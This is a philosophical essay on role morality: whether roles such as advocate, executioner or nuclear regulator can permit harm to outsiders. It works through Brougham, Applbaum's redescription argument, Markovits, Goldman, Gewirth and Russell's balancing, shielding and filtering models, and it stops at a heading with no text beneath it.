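# Whether professional roles can create moral permissions to harm outsiders

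## What it means to claim that a role permits harm

To claim a role-based permission is to claim that one's role makes it morally permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong. Lawyers claim this when they argue for what they know to be false, soldiers when they kill, and business executives when they ruin a rival firm and the people who work there. Philosophers discuss such claims under the name role morality, a branch of professional ethics. They disagree about whether an institution can, by creating a role and writing rules for it, change what the person in that role may morally do to people who never agreed to those rules.

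The best-known statement of the claim comes from Henry Brougham, the barrister who defended Caroline of Brunswick before the House of Lords in 1820. Her husband, George IV, wanted to be rid of her, and the Lords were hearing evidence on a bill to take away her title and end the marriage. According to *HL Deb 03 October 1820 vol 3 cc112-78*, Hansard's published account of the debate, Brougham told the peers that an advocate at work knows "but one person in the world", his client. He said the advocate must protect that client "at all hazards and costs to all others", including himself, and must disregard the suffering or destruction he brings on anyone else, even if he throws his country into confusion.

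Brougham could have produced evidence of the King's many affairs and of his marriage to Maria Fitzherbert. According to the Tennessee Bar Association's TBA Law Blog, revealing this might have set off a constitutional crisis and perhaps brought down the King and his government. Brougham held the evidence back in his speech of 3 October, but he assured the Lords that even the youngest member of his profession would use it if the defence needed it, so the speech was partly a threat. The King was in effect a party to the quarrel, but a crisis would also have affected his subjects, who were outsiders to it.

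More than two centuries earlier, the French essayist Michel de Montaigne had described similar work in *Essays of Michel de Montaigne*, with none of Brougham's pride. He thought that every government has "necessary offices" that are vicious as well as abject, which serve society as poisons serve health, and that the public good requires some men to betray, lie and massacre. Montaigne left such work to others, whom he called "more obedient and more supple", and said that the bold citizens who take it on sacrifice their honour and conscience for their country. He accepted that someone has to do the job, but not that the need for it makes the person who does it innocent. A judge who hears "someone has to do it" should therefore find out whether the speaker means only that the job is necessary or also that the person who does it is blameless.

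### Roles, rules and the people outside them

A role is a position in an institution, defined by rules or expectations that apply to whoever holds it. In *Morality and Role Obligations*, the philosopher Sophia Moreau uses "institution" broadly, to mean any set of practices or customs that places people in publicly recognised positions and so makes certain relationships possible. By that definition, an army is an institution, and so is a family, even though it has no written code.

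A role obligation is what the rules of a role require of its holder. It is not necessarily a moral obligation, and much confusion comes from conflating the two. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Arthur Isak Applbaum (2000) uses the example of a campaign strategist who smears an opponent. The rules of her role may require her to use every legal trick, but it would take a different argument to show that morality requires campaign strategists to obey those rules. Applbaum thinks the claim about the rules may be true but justifies little. He rejects the claim about morality, which would justify a lot.

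Moreau is more sympathetic to roles. It seems to her that many of the obligations people feel most strongly, as parents, hosts or army officers, get part of their content and force from institutions. She also leaves open the possibility that even an unjust institution can create real obligations, which other considerations may then outweigh. But she counts an obligation as moral only if carrying it out is consistent with respect for everyone as people with equally valuable lives. If that is right, nobody can establish a moral obligation to harm someone by looking at the role alone, without also considering the person who would be harmed.

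That person may be a participant or an outsider. A participant takes part in a practice on terms that could bind her to its rules, as a boxer does. An outsider is someone the practice harms even though she has neither joined it nor accepted its rules. Either of them can be harmed without being wronged. To wrong someone is to fail in a duty owed to that person, which gives her a complaint of her own. A shopkeeper who sells better bread harms the baker next door without wronging him. Applbaum also speaks of violating persons, by which he means denying or damaging their capacity for moral agency, mainly through deception and coercion.

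Some moral theories give these complaints no independent weight. Applbaum concedes that if straightforward consequentialism is true, and only the total of benefits and burdens matters, there is no deep objection to an adversary profession whose benefits offset its burdens. He argues from the opposing view, on which a justification must offer each burdened person reasons she could reasonably accept. A reader who rejects that view will find much of the problem easier than he does, but will still have to show that the benefits do offset the burdens.

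### A duty, a permission, an excuse, an escape from punishment

When someone says "my role allows it", the role might give the person a duty to a client, permission to harm third parties, an excuse for having harmed them, or freedom from legal punishment. Each can exist without the others.

Brougham argued from a lawyer's duty to her client to a permission to harm others. The permission follows if the duty still holds after every moral objection has been considered, because a lawyer who has such a duty may act on it. But the duty holds only if the objections of the people she harms have already been answered, so she can't use it to answer them. If "duty" means only what her profession's rules demand, or what she promised her client, then those objections haven't been considered yet and the permission is still unproved.

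Applbaum writes that a promise to wrong another has no moral force, whether a contract killer or a "contract liar" makes it. This is because a client can release his lawyer from what she owes him, but not from what she owes a stranger, whose complaint isn't his to waive.

A duty to a client still has some moral weight. A doctor who misses lunch with a friend because a patient has collapsed breaks a promise but does nothing wrong. This is mostly because the patient's need outweighs the friend's small claim, and a passing doctor with no patient of her own would have had nearly the same reason to stop. Someone who appeals to a role to justify harm usually claims more than that a serious need outweighs a minor promise. Philosophers disagree over whether a role can let its holder set ordinary moral reasons aside or only adds duties to be weighed alongside them.

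A justification makes an act permissible, while an excuse leaves it wrong but lessens the blame. The difference matters to the victim. If the lawyer's act was justified, the victim has suffered bad luck and has no complaint against the lawyer. If the lawyer only had an excuse, the victim still has a complaint, and the lawyer may owe an apology or some repair. Brougham was careful about a related distinction, between denying conduct and defending it, when his client's interest depended on it. He said that if he attacked the King at that point, he would seem to be justifying or extenuating conduct that the Queen flatly denied.

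*Cross-Examining the Truthful Witness* (Lawry, 1996) retells an English murder trial of 1840 that shows how easily people mistake an excuse for a permission. Charles Phillips was defending Benjamin Courvoisier, a valet accused of killing his employer, Lord William Russell. Believing at first that Courvoisier was innocent, Phillips questioned the maid, Sarah Mancer, hard enough that some observers thought he was hinting at her guilt. Then Courvoisier confessed to him but refused to change his plea. Phillips consulted one of the judges, who told him to carry on and use "all fair arguments arising on the evidence".

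The next important witness was Charlotte Piolaine, who kept a hotel. Courvoisier had left a parcel with her that contained silver stolen from Russell's house. Phillips was by now reasonably certain that she was telling the truth about the parcel, but he attacked her anyway, suggesting that her hotel might be a gaming house.

Phillips could plead that he did not know the truth when he treated the maid as he did. Lawry thinks that he went overboard with Piolaine, and attributes this to surprise, since Phillips had fifteen minutes' warning of her appearance and no idea of her motives. That is a decent excuse, but it doesn't settle whether an advocate with a week to prepare would have been permitted to ask the same questions. A permission would have to cover that advocate too.

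Freedom from punishment is easier to tell apart from the rest, at least in principle. Montaigne wrote that "there are vices that are lawful", and that some good or excusable actions are unlawful. In a modern version of the point, Lawry opposes any enforceable rule on cross-examining truthful witnesses, because he doubts that anyone could draft one to fit the variety of cases. He still thinks that lawyers who regularly discredit such witnesses deserve "not punishment but disdain" from their colleagues. There can be good reasons to leave a wrong unpunished, so a lawyer who has broken no law and faces no disciplinary hearing has not yet shown that she was permitted to act as she did.

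### Badland and Roland

Applbaum imagines two neighbouring societies to show what is odd about acting for a client. In Badland, everyone pursues his own advantage and harms others whenever he can do so without penalty. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. Applbaum allows that Badland might even be a just society if its laws were strict enough, but nobody would admire the people in it.

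In neighboring Roland, people want the same things but never pursue them for themselves. Each appoints a trustee and serves as trustee for somebody else. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono, and thinks she owes it to Arista to get the best price. Arista lobbies the legislature for a law that lets Bono get rid of his poisons quickly, whatever the risk to Comity's health. Bono uses the legal system to free Comity from her debt to Arista. The same people as in Badland, or their counterparts, get cheated, poisoned and left unpaid. But everyone in Roland has met their professional obligations and is proud of their virtue.

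Applbaum calls this the problem of hired hands. If it would be wrong for Comity to sell a worthless painting for her own profit, how can it become her duty to sell it when a client gets the money? Her motive is better when she gains nothing from the painting, and that may affect how we judge her character. But it is hard to see why it should matter to Bono, who pays the same price for the same painting either way.

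The match between the two countries isn't exact. Bully simply dumps his waste, while Arista has to persuade a legislature, and Comity presumably has a trustee who can lobby against her. Cutthroat just keeps the money, while Bono has to get his client's debt past a court. A defense of Roland should probably start with these differences, because they affect what the victims can do about the harm. But then the justification comes from the legislature and the courts, not from the fact of acting for a client. Nor does this defense cover the sale of the painting, where no court or legislature stands between the seller and the buyer.

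### Four blanks to fill in

A claim such as "I was only doing my job" is too vague to test. To turn it into something testable, a judge has to fill in four blanks:

1. What did the person do, described without any role words?
2. Whom did it harm, and how?
3. Which rule does the person rely on, and does that rule permit the act or require it?
4. What would the verdict be if there were no role?

Suppose a defence lawyer's client is on trial for robbery and has told her that he did it. A woman who saw him testifies because a court has ordered her to. Her testimony is accurate and leaves out nothing that would help the accused. The lawyer knows this and cross-examines the witness to make her look like a liar.

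For the act, "cross-examination", "testing the evidence" and "zealous advocacy" all have to go, since each of them brings the courtroom's approval along with it. "Lying" should go too, at least to begin with, because a question asserts nothing. What remains is roughly this: one person knows that another is telling the truth, and questions her in public so that a group of strangers will decide that she isn't. (Some defenders of the profession would reject even this, on the ground that the practice has made it a different act.)

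The most obvious person harmed is the witness, who may lose her reputation and be humiliated in front of people she has to live among. The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman held that lawyers have a strict duty to discredit a truthful witness when it helps the client, but he admitted that the injury to a truthful complainant in a rape case is severe. Lawry reports that Freedman found he could no longer inflict it and stopped taking those cases. If the tactic works, the jurors have a complaint too. In one respect they fit Applbaum's idea of violation better than the witness does, because the lawyer sets out to corrupt their judgment. The two complaints are best kept separate, since a reply that satisfies the jurors might not address the harm to the witness.

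Lawry traces how the rule changed across three editions of the American Bar Association's (ABA) standards for criminal defence lawyers. In 1971 the association told lawyers not to use cross-examination to discredit a witness they knew to be truthful. In 1980 it deleted that sentence, explaining that the restriction would leave some defendants with no effective defence. In 1991 it went further, stating that knowing a witness is truthful "does not preclude cross-examination". In the published third edition, ABA (1993), the association described the standards as a guide to professional conduct.

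Over twenty years an explicit prohibition disappeared, while the experience of a truthful witness under attack presumably stayed much the same. The association may have been right to make the change. If so, the change was justified by the defendant's need for an effective defence, and a judge should test that reason directly. The phrase "does not preclude" also only removes an obstacle to cross-examination. Freedman goes much further and defends a strict duty, as does the ABA's own commentary of 1980, which treated forgoing vigorous cross-examination for a client who has admitted guilt as a breach of duty.

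Testing whether a role permits harm requires comparing an act done in the role with the same act done without it, and people often choose the wrong comparison, usually without noticing. The comparison should remove the role and keep everything else the same. For a lawyer who discredits a truthful witness, that includes the prison sentence the client faces, so someone who humiliates a stranger for fun is a poor comparison. Suppose instead that a man has robbed a shop and his neighbours have met to decide what to do about him. A woman truthfully tells them what she saw. A friend of the robber knows she is right but tries to make her look like a liar so that the robber will get off. Most people would say that the friend wrongs her, and she would have good reason to be angry with him.

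If the accused were innocent and the neighbours meant to hang him, the friend might well be permitted to do it without having any role. A lawyer in the same position would then not need a role-based permission either. The claim that a role permits harm can be tested only in cases where the act would be wrong for someone without the role.

It remains unclear whether a subpoenaed witness is an outsider. She takes part in the trial by swearing an oath, the judge can protect her from the worst questions, and the prosecutor can try to repair the damage afterwards. She also lives under a legal system that would call on other witnesses if she were ever on trial. But she is there because a court ordered her to come under threat of penalty, and she has no stake in who wins and no advocate of her own. She accepted a duty to tell the truth when she took the oath, and it would be strange to infer that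 she also agreed to let someone punish her for telling it.

A witness probably participates in giving evidence but is an outsider to the contest between the lawyers. Piolaine may be a harder case than a witness under subpoena, since it isn't clear that anyone compelled her. She came forward late, for reasons Phillips could only guess at. Even if she volunteered, a defender of the lawyer would have to say which terms she accepted by coming forward, and whether they included being portrayed as a liar for giving an accurate account.

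## Whether the role changes what the act is

The first of the four blanks is for a description of the act without any role words, and some defenders of the professions refuse to fill it in. At the end of a discussion of the executioner of Paris in *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) suggested that lawyers might accurately be called serial liars, because they repeatedly try to make others believe what they think is false. Good lawyers replied, with some indignation, that he had misdescribed the practice of law. In *Are Lawyers Liars?* (1998), he argued that the profession was misdescribing it.

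He calls the lawyers' objection the argument of redescription. On this argument, a practice turns an act into a different act, so the ordinary moral charge no longer fits. Advocacy is then not lying, execution is not killing, and a company that walks away from a contract has only failed to perform, not broken a promise. Unlike someone who justifies an act by admitting it and giving a reason, someone who redescribes it denies having done the thing that needed a reason.

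### Acts that exist only inside a practice

The argument draws on John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), which distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. In Rawls's example, a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, and the father says that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father has to talk about protecting people and letting them sleep in peace. The father answers the first question by citing the rules and the second by explaining what the rules are good for.

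Rawls argued that in some practices the rules come before the acts they cover. Anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a shaped piece of wood, but nobody can steal a base or strike out except in a game of baseball. A batter therefore can't ask whether it would be best for him to have four strikes on this occasion. If he did, Rawls thought it would be kindest to treat the question as a joke. The batter may campaign to change the rule, but then he speaks as a reformer and no longer as a batter. If someone challenges a move he makes in the game, he can only point to the rules.

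John Searle developed a similar idea in *Speech Acts* (1969). Some rules regulate things people would do anyway, as table manners regulate eating. Others, which he called constitutive rules, make new kinds of act possible by specifying that one thing counts as another in a certain setting. Searle imagined observers who describe American football only by the players' movements. They would notice that men in similar shirts regularly cluster in a circle, but they would never learn what a touchdown was.

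Much of what happens in court has this form. For example, a juror who says "guilty" over breakfast does not convict anyone. On the strongest version of the argument, a critic who calls the advocate a liar resembles Searle's observers, because he records the sounds she makes but misses what she is doing. Her statements get their meaning from a trial in which another lawyer will say the opposite and everyone knows that each lawyer speaks for one side. On this view, a critic who dislikes the arrangement should take that up with the people who design trials. Applbaum recognizes the challenge to his own inquiry. He asks how a role can permit an act that would otherwise be wrong, and the defender replies that "there is no otherwise", because the act does not exist outside the role.

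Rawls claimed much less. He called it "entirely wrong" to read him as saying that people are justified as long as they follow their society's practices. His point was a logical one about which kind of answer suits which kind of question, and he thought people could be as radical as they liked about the practices themselves. In a closing footnote, he added that he thought practices define relatively few of the actions of the moral life. He therefore supports the claim that nobody can convict without a court, but not the further claim that a person who convicts someone has done nothing besides convict them.

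### Why the old description usually stays true

Applbaum replies that a practice adds descriptions to an act without removing the ones it already had. A lawyer engaged in zealous advocacy may also be causing people to believe things she knows are false, and we can judge what she does under either description. This is compatible with Searle's work because, as Applbaum notes, Searle never denied that one could describe a game or a trial in brute facts, only that such a description would be adequate. Whether it is adequate depends on its purpose. Understanding football requires the concept of a touchdown, but an observer who had never heard of the game could still report that a player had broken his leg.

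Applbaum's notes include the example of the Florentine strappado, in which torturers hoisted a prisoner until his arms nearly left their sockets. Rules limited how far they could go. Machiavelli went through it six times, and his prison sonnets imply that victims could protest if they were hoisted too high. The strappado was still torture, even though it was a practice with a procedure and a ground of complaint.

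The reply needs qualifying, because a practice can make an old description of an act false, though only by changing the facts the description depends on. Whoever judges the act can check whether those facts have changed. An actor who announces that he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying, because nobody in a theatre audience is supposed to believe him. Applbaum allows that false beliefs induced in art, amusement or play may not count as deception, or at least not as the presumptively wrong kind, when they don't influence anyone's will. A lawyer's deception does aim at the will, because she wants jurors to believe something and vote accordingly.

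Some readers told Applbaum that lying was a bad example, because the ABA's Model Rules already forbid lawyers to engage in dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation. He answered that the detailed rules redefine those words. According to one official comment, people in a negotiation do not ordinarily take estimates of value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. So a lawyer might say that her client will never accept less than $200,000 when she knows he would take $150,000. Applbaum asks why anyone makes such statements if nobody takes them as fact. Presumably lawyers make them because the other side sometimes believes them. He concludes that lawyers may not be liars as the rules define the word, which he writes as "Liars®", but "might still be liars" in the ordinary sense.

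Whether someone who breaks a contract and pays damages has also broken their word depends on what both sides understood the contract to mean. If two shipping firms both understand "we will deliver" to mean "we will deliver or pay damages", a firm that pays has done what it said it would do. But a retired couple who hire a builder probably took him at his word. If he drops them for a better job, they can say that he told them he would come, that they turned other builders away because of it, and that he didn't come. They can make this complaint without using the words "promise" or "contract". This matters because a defender might object that promising is itself a practice, as Rawls thought it plainly was, so "promise" is no more basic than "contract". Applbaum also points to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that the wrong of breaking a promise doesn't depend on a social practice of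 promising.

### Punishment and poker

The reply is harder to accept where the new description seems plainly better than the old one. Suppose that officials lock a man up for six years because a fair trial has shown that he robbed a bank. "They punished him" sounds right, and "they held him captive" sounds perverse. But the second description is also true, because he is behind a door he can't open. If he complains, the officials can answer that he robbed the bank, that he had fair warning of the penalty, and that they heard his side before deciding. Rawls built facts like these into his definition of punishment, which requires a breach of a law already on the books, established by due process. The word "punishment" has moral weight because it is shorthand for such facts.

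Rawls imagined an institution called "telishment", for which some of those facts don't hold. Its senior officials may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent man if there is a wave of similar crimes and they believe that society would benefit. Telishment has offices, rules and limits on discretion, so an official could correctly say that the man was telished rather than framed. Rawls still thought the institution indefensible, because nothing would check the officials and citizens would never know whether a convict had been punished or telished. Others will think that the main objection is the innocent man's own complaint. Both objections are to what the practice does to people, and they aren't answered by the practice having its own name for the act.

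In poker, a player who bets heavily on a weak hand gives his opponent a false belief and takes her money as a result. Applbaum's remark about play doesn't quite cover this, since the player does aim to influence her will by getting her to fold. A better defence is that she accepted a game in which each of them would try to do this to the other. Calling the deception a "bluff" doesn't show that she accepted it, and wouldn't excuse deceiving someone who thought she was being told the truth about a debt.

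### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson is a hard case for anyone who thinks that a role changes the act. According to The Paris Review's *The Bloody Family History of the Guillotine*, he took over his sick father's work on the scaffold in 1754, at fifteen, and succeeded him as royal executioner in 1778. In December 1789 the new National Assembly debated whether executioners could be full citizens. The Abbé Maury opposed it, saying that good men shudder at someone who "murders his fellow creatures". Sanson wrote to the Assembly that either crime must go unpunished or "an executioner is needed to punish it". The two men agreed about what an executioner physically does, but Maury called it murder and Sanson called it punishment.

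In January 1793 Sanson executed Louis XVI, whom he had served. Over twelve months of the Terror he had orders to execute more than two thousand people, including Danton, who had helped overthrow the monarchy. By the time he handed over to his son in 1795, he had presided over nearly three thousand deaths.

Even if carrying out a just sentence is a different act from killing, Sanson can use that description only when the sentence is just. Robespierre called the Terror "speedy, severe and inflexible justice", but it is hard to believe that sentences passed at that rate all met Rawls's conditions for punishment. Sanson's movements were the same either way. To know whether he was punishing a criminal or killing an innocent person, he would have had to look into the trial, which professional detachment required him to leave to others. If he calls his act punishment whatever the trial was like,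 the word also covers telishment and shows only that he was doing his job.

It may be unfair to expect an executioner to retry two thousand cases, and he could reasonably have feared for his own life. But those are excuses, and they don't change the moral status of the killing. The Paris Review also quotes a diary in which Sanson laments that "great citizens and good men" keep going to the guillotine. The diary survives only in extracts published by his grandson, who had reasons to portray Sanson as reluctant. If it is genuine, Sanson had formed a view of the verdicts and can't plead ignorance.

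A defender might redescribe the actor instead of the act, saying that the office of executioner beheaded the King and Sanson merely occupied the office. Applbaum calls this the "no-hands solution" to the problem of hired hands. Thomas Hobbes held something close to it in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that when a man bound by covenant obeys a command that breaks the law of nature, the person who gave the command breaks that law, not the man who obeys. On this view, Louis would be answerable for the early deaths in Paris and his enemies for his own death, while Sanson, who was there throughout, would be answerable for none of them.

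Talk of offices acting is partly right. A judge's rulings stand after she retires because they were the court's rulings, and institutions need some such convention to keep track of who owes what. But an office can't carry out an execution without a machine and someone to work it. In 1847 Charles-Henri Sanson's grandson, also an executioner, told the government that he couldn't carry out that day's execution because he had pawned the guillotine, though his office was intact. "The state executed him" and "Sanson executed him" can both be true.

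### A lawyer who accepts the charge

The legal scholar Daniel Markovits (2003), in *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View*, grants most of what the critics say. He writes that lawyers' duties require them to lie, cheat and abuse, and admits that he chose these loaded words on purpose. Lawyers argue for versions of the facts that they don't believe, use procedure to force settlements, and attack truthful witnesses. He thinks gentler rules would reduce this conduct but couldn't end it while lawyers remain advocates and leave the judging to others.

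Markovits separates two accusations against lawyers. The first is that they unfairly favour their clients, which calls for an answer addressed to everyone affected. The second is that they practise particular vices, and he thinks this accusation stands even if the first is completely answered. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a dictator will kill twenty prisoners unless Jim kills one of them. Impartial morality may favour killing the one, and the prisoners may even ask Jim to do it, but he would still have killed someone, against his own deepest commitments. A lawyer's wrongs are far smaller, but Markovits thinks she gives up more of her integrity than Jim does, because she commits them for a living.

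Markovits returns to redescription here, as something the lawyer says to herself. *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice* (Zipursky 2010) reviews the book in which he later set out the idea. The idea is that a lawyer can replace her ordinary ideals of honesty and fair play with fidelity to her client and "negative capability", a phrase from Keats that here means roughly the ability to set aside one's own judgment and speak for someone else. She can then see herself as loyally representing people and helping to make the courts legitimate. Markovits doubts that today's lawyers can sustain this view of themselves, because the bar has become less insular, and he titles his last chapter "Tragic Villains".

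None of this gives the lawyer permission to harm outsiders. Markovits says explicitly that justifying her work to its victims is a separate task, and her integrity doesn't accomplish it. Whether the lawyer can live with herself doesn't answer the complaint of a truthful witness who has lost her reputation. Sanson, too, had a reputation for integrity. The Paris Review reports that even English visitors who hated the Revolution spoke glowingly of him, and that there were many stories about his good manners and love of gardening.

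Zipursky thinks that Markovits concedes too much. He imagines one of O. J. Simpson's lawyers waking at three in the morning, picturing his client committing the murders, then going to court and attacking a prosecution witness. Zipursky says that this lawyer hasn't lied, because cross-examination needn't assert anything and picturing a client's guilt one night isn't the same as having a settled belief in it. He adds that a lawyer who keeps to the rules doesn't cheat. He is right that a lawyer with doubts is different from a lawyer who knows. But his example doesn't help the lawyer who cross-examines the truthful witness to the robbery. Even if we don't call what she does lying or cheating, she is still trying to make a jury disbelieve someone she knows to be right.

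### Stating the complaint without the practice's words

One test of a redescription is whether the person harmed could state the complaint without any of the practice's vocabulary. The witness could say, "You knew I was telling the truth, and you tried to make them think I was a liar." An innocent man on Sanson's scaffold could also state his complaint this way. A batter who has struck out could not, because without the rules of baseball, all that happened is that he swung at a ball three times and missed.

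A complaint that passes this test may still have a good answer. A bank robber, for example, can say in plain words that people have locked him up for six years. Passing shows only that he is owed an answer and that renaming the act doesn't count as one. The answer should pass the same test. "You robbed a bank, you knew what we do to people who rob banks, and we heard your side first" passes easily. Someone who can defend a lawyer's act only by calling it "zealous advocacy" hasn't yet given a reason.

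The test works in one direction only, because some wrongs can only be described in the practice's vocabulary. An umpire who takes a bribe to call a batter out after two strikes wrongs the batter, who can't explain how without mentioning strikes. This difficulty mostly affects participants, whose complaint is that someone broke the rules they were relying on. Outsiders seldom rely on those rules and can usually describe what happened to them in ordinary words.

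## How far a role can set ordinary moral reasons aside

A lawyer might accept a witness's description of what happened in court and still say that the harm to the witness was not for her to consider, because her job was to look after her client and leave everyone else to the judge. She is claiming that some of the reasons against her conduct didn't apply to her.

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom examined claims like hers in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975). *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers* (Wu, 2025) quotes his verdict that the lawyer's world is at best "a simplified moral world", often an amoral one, and perhaps more than occasionally an immoral one. Wasserstrom traced this to role-differentiated behaviour, in which people put aside considerations that would otherwise matter a great deal or even settle the question. Once a lawyer has taken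 on a client, he wrote, she is in essence an "amoral technician" whose skills serve whatever legal end the client wants. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the essay give examples from outside the criminal courts, such as drafting a will that disinherits a client's children because they are anti-war activists.

Wasserstrom put the burden of proof on whoever defends setting ordinary moral reasons aside because of a professional role. He thought criminal defence lawyers could meet it, because losing one's liberty is so serious and the state has such vast resources for prosecution. He doubted the same argument would work for most other lawyers.

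He compared lawyers to parents, who may care more about their own children's interests than about those of other children, even needier ones. But this comparison supports only favouring a client, not injuring other people for the client's sake. A mother may pay for her son's piano lessons even when the boy next door needs the money more, but she may not injure that boy so that her son gets his place in the school concert.

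### Strong and weak role differentiation

Alan Goldman supplied the standard terms in *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics* (1980). Dallas Willard's *How to Make 'Professional Ethics' Ethics* (1985) summarises the book as saying that a role is strongly differentiated if its holder must use special principles, or must give the role's own norms more weight than they would have elsewhere. Weak role differentiation is the more modest view that a role adds duties and changes the circumstances, but its holder still weighs everything by the principles that apply to everyone.

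Suppose a judge has to decide whether a landlord may evict a family that has fallen behind with the rent. The law entitles him to evict them, but he is rich and they have nowhere to go. If the judge's role is weakly differentiated, she weighs the family's need together with the value of predictable law and her own oath, and decides on the balance of these reasons. If it is strongly differentiated, she may have to give the family's need less weight than a neighbour would, or none, and order the eviction even if the balance of all these reasons is against it.

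Goldman set demanding conditions for strong differentiation. The profession must serve a vital social function, and some central value of the institution must go unrealised unless its members put certain moral considerations aside. That value must also be worth the moral price. He concluded that judges, prosecutors and police officers meet these conditions, but that lawyers in general, doctors and business managers do not. So a doctor can't defend keeping someone alive against his wishes simply by saying that doctors prolong life, and a manager can't defend a wrong simply by saying that managers pursue profit. (A footnote in Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, lists Goldman among those who deny that roles are strongly differentiated, which fits his verdict on lawyers but not his verdict on judges.)

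Goldman's conditions compare what an institution achieves with the harm its methods do. If a role meets them, society has a reason to keep the institution, but a particular person who is harmed may not have a reason to accept that harm.

### Gewirth's attack on a separate morality

In 1986 Alan Gewirth criticised a similar claim, which he called the separatist thesis, that professionals' expertise and roles give them rights and duties that may be contrary to those in the rest of morality. According to *Virtuous Leadership and the Separatist Thesis* (von Eschenbach, 2023), Gewirth argued that all agents have equal rights to freedom and well-being because anyone needs both in order to act at all. He allowed that someone may infringe a right to prevent the violation of another right, or when it conflicts with a right that is more necessary for action. He also allowed infringements that the rules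 of an institution justify, and he counted professions as institutions.

But an institution qualifies only if everyone subject to it has freely consented to its rules, or if the rules protect and promote the well-being of everyone subject to them. The way it operates must also respect the same equal rights. A profession that meets these requirements gets its permissions from the principle that binds everyone else, so Gewirth concluded that it has no separate morality. The requirement about how the institution operates is especially important for outsiders, because a club can have the consent of all its members and serve them well while it poisons the river for people downstream.

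Von Eschenbach finds this account circular and doubts that it covers everything professionals may do. His example is Marcus Luttrell, a US Navy SEAL whose squad met some goat herders during a secret operation in Afghanistan in 2005. The herders would almost certainly tell the local Taliban if the squad let them go. Von Eschenbach argues that if killing them were permissible, the reason couldn't be that it protected the herders' own rights, so professional morality must contain something that Gewirth left out. This is a weak example for the separatist. If anything could justify killing the herders, it would be the need to save the squad, and a group of stranded civilians could give the same justification. The soldier's role makes the killing harder to defend, because its rules forbid attacks on noncombatants.

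The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (not Monroe Freedman, who defended attacks on truthful witnesses) offered separatists a better argument in 1978. He rejected the idea that people who join a profession tacitly promise to follow its morality, because a promise to do evil binds weakly or not at all. He thought instead that professionals commit themselves from the outset to a different ordering of values. Many devoted doctors and lawyers would probably recognise themselves in this description. But a person whom a lawyer harms has made no such commitment, and can reasonably ask why the lawyer's ordering of values should decide what happens to him.

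### Three models and one reactor

Russell describes three ways a role might change what its holder ought to do, which he calls balancing, shielding and filtering. He tests them on a dispute over a nuclear reactor.

On 18 November 2007 the reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut down for routine maintenance. Inspectors from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission then learned that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators, in breach of national and international standards. The commission decided to keep the reactor closed until the operators installed them. But the reactor was one of only a handful in the world that made medical isotopes, which hospitals used in tens of millions of scans and cancer treatments every year. Within a few weeks the shortages were worse than anyone had expected.

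The prime minister, Stephen Harper, and the minister of natural resources, Gary Lunn, pressed the commission's president, Linda Keen, to let the reactor restart at once, but she refused. She estimated the risk of a major failure without the generators at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate. The House of Commons then voted unanimously for an emergency law to overrule her, which allowed a restart as early as 16 December. Workers finished the upgrade within a few months, without incident. By then Lunn had accused Keen of a "lack of leadership", and the government had removed her as president.

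Keen told a parliamentary committee that her commission had no authority to take the isotopes into account. She thought it proper for Parliament to weigh them against nuclear safety and overrule her, but she objected to ministers pressing her to change a safety ruling. Russell assumes, for the sake of argument, that Parliament weighed the two correctly and that restarting the reactor was the better course.

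On the balancing model, which Russell attributes to David Luban and Applbaum, a role only adds reasons to be weighed with all the others. Keen has to weigh her mandate against the needs of the patients who are missing scans. Russell argues that, on this model, if Parliament was right about the balance, Keen was wrong to refuse and wrong even to think that the isotopes weren't her concern. He considers this unfair to her, because there is no point in keeping regulators at arm's length from the government if each of them decides everything on the total balance of reasons.

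Someone who favours balancing can answer that Keen and Parliament had different choices to make. Parliament could reopen the reactor openly, by passing a law. If Keen had reopened it under pressure from a minister, she would have weakened every later safety ruling, and she knew Parliament could act within weeks if she held out. Those facts should be weighed too. Russell doubts that anyone can defend Keen this way without giving up balancing, but it seems possible to weigh the value of a regulator's independence without ignoring any other reason. Keen's conduct is therefore less of a problem for the balancing model than he suggests, though her own explanation of it still is, because she said she could not consider the isotopes at all.

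On the shielding model, a legitimate role comes with its own moral code. Reasons from outside the role help determine whether it is legitimate, but if it is, only its own rules determine what its holder should do. Russell attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Tim Dare. Legitimacy is all or nothing, and a role can be unwise or unfair and still be legitimate. On this model, Keen acted rightly because her mandate was nuclear safety and she followed it.

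Michael Quinlan, a longtime British civil servant, gave a gentler example. If someone asks whether the prime minister is doing a good job, a cabinet minister must say yes, an opposition front-bencher must say no, and a civil servant must refuse to answer. A commentator can say what he thinks, but Quinlan thought it silly to conclude that commentators are more moral than the others. Yet he also held that no role overrides honesty or the duty to avoid "gratuitous hurt to other people". Russell replies that if reasons from outside a role don't apply, it is hard to see why these should. The word "gratuitous" also narrows Quinlan's exception, since a lawyer who humiliates a truthful witness does so for a purpose.

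Russell prefers the filtering model, in which a role excludes some outside reasons and leaves the rest in place. He draws on Joseph Raz's distinction between first-order reasons, which count for or against an act, and second-order reasons, which are reasons to act or not to act on other reasons. For Raz, an exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are.

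Raz's example is a soldier called Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives him weighty reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that the friend may be right but says that it isn't for a subordinate to decide what is best. To outweigh the friend's reasons, the order would have to be stronger than they are, but it can exclude them without being stronger, because Jeremy then doesn't weigh them at all. The exclusion has limits, however, and Jeremy should refuse an order to torture the tradesman.

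To apply the filtering model, one asks whether the role is legitimate, determines which reasons it excludes, and weighs the rest. If the role excludes no reasons, the model becomes ordinary balancing. Keen's role excluded the isotope shortage and left only nuclear safety to consider, which plainly required keeping the reactor shut.

### The buried bodies

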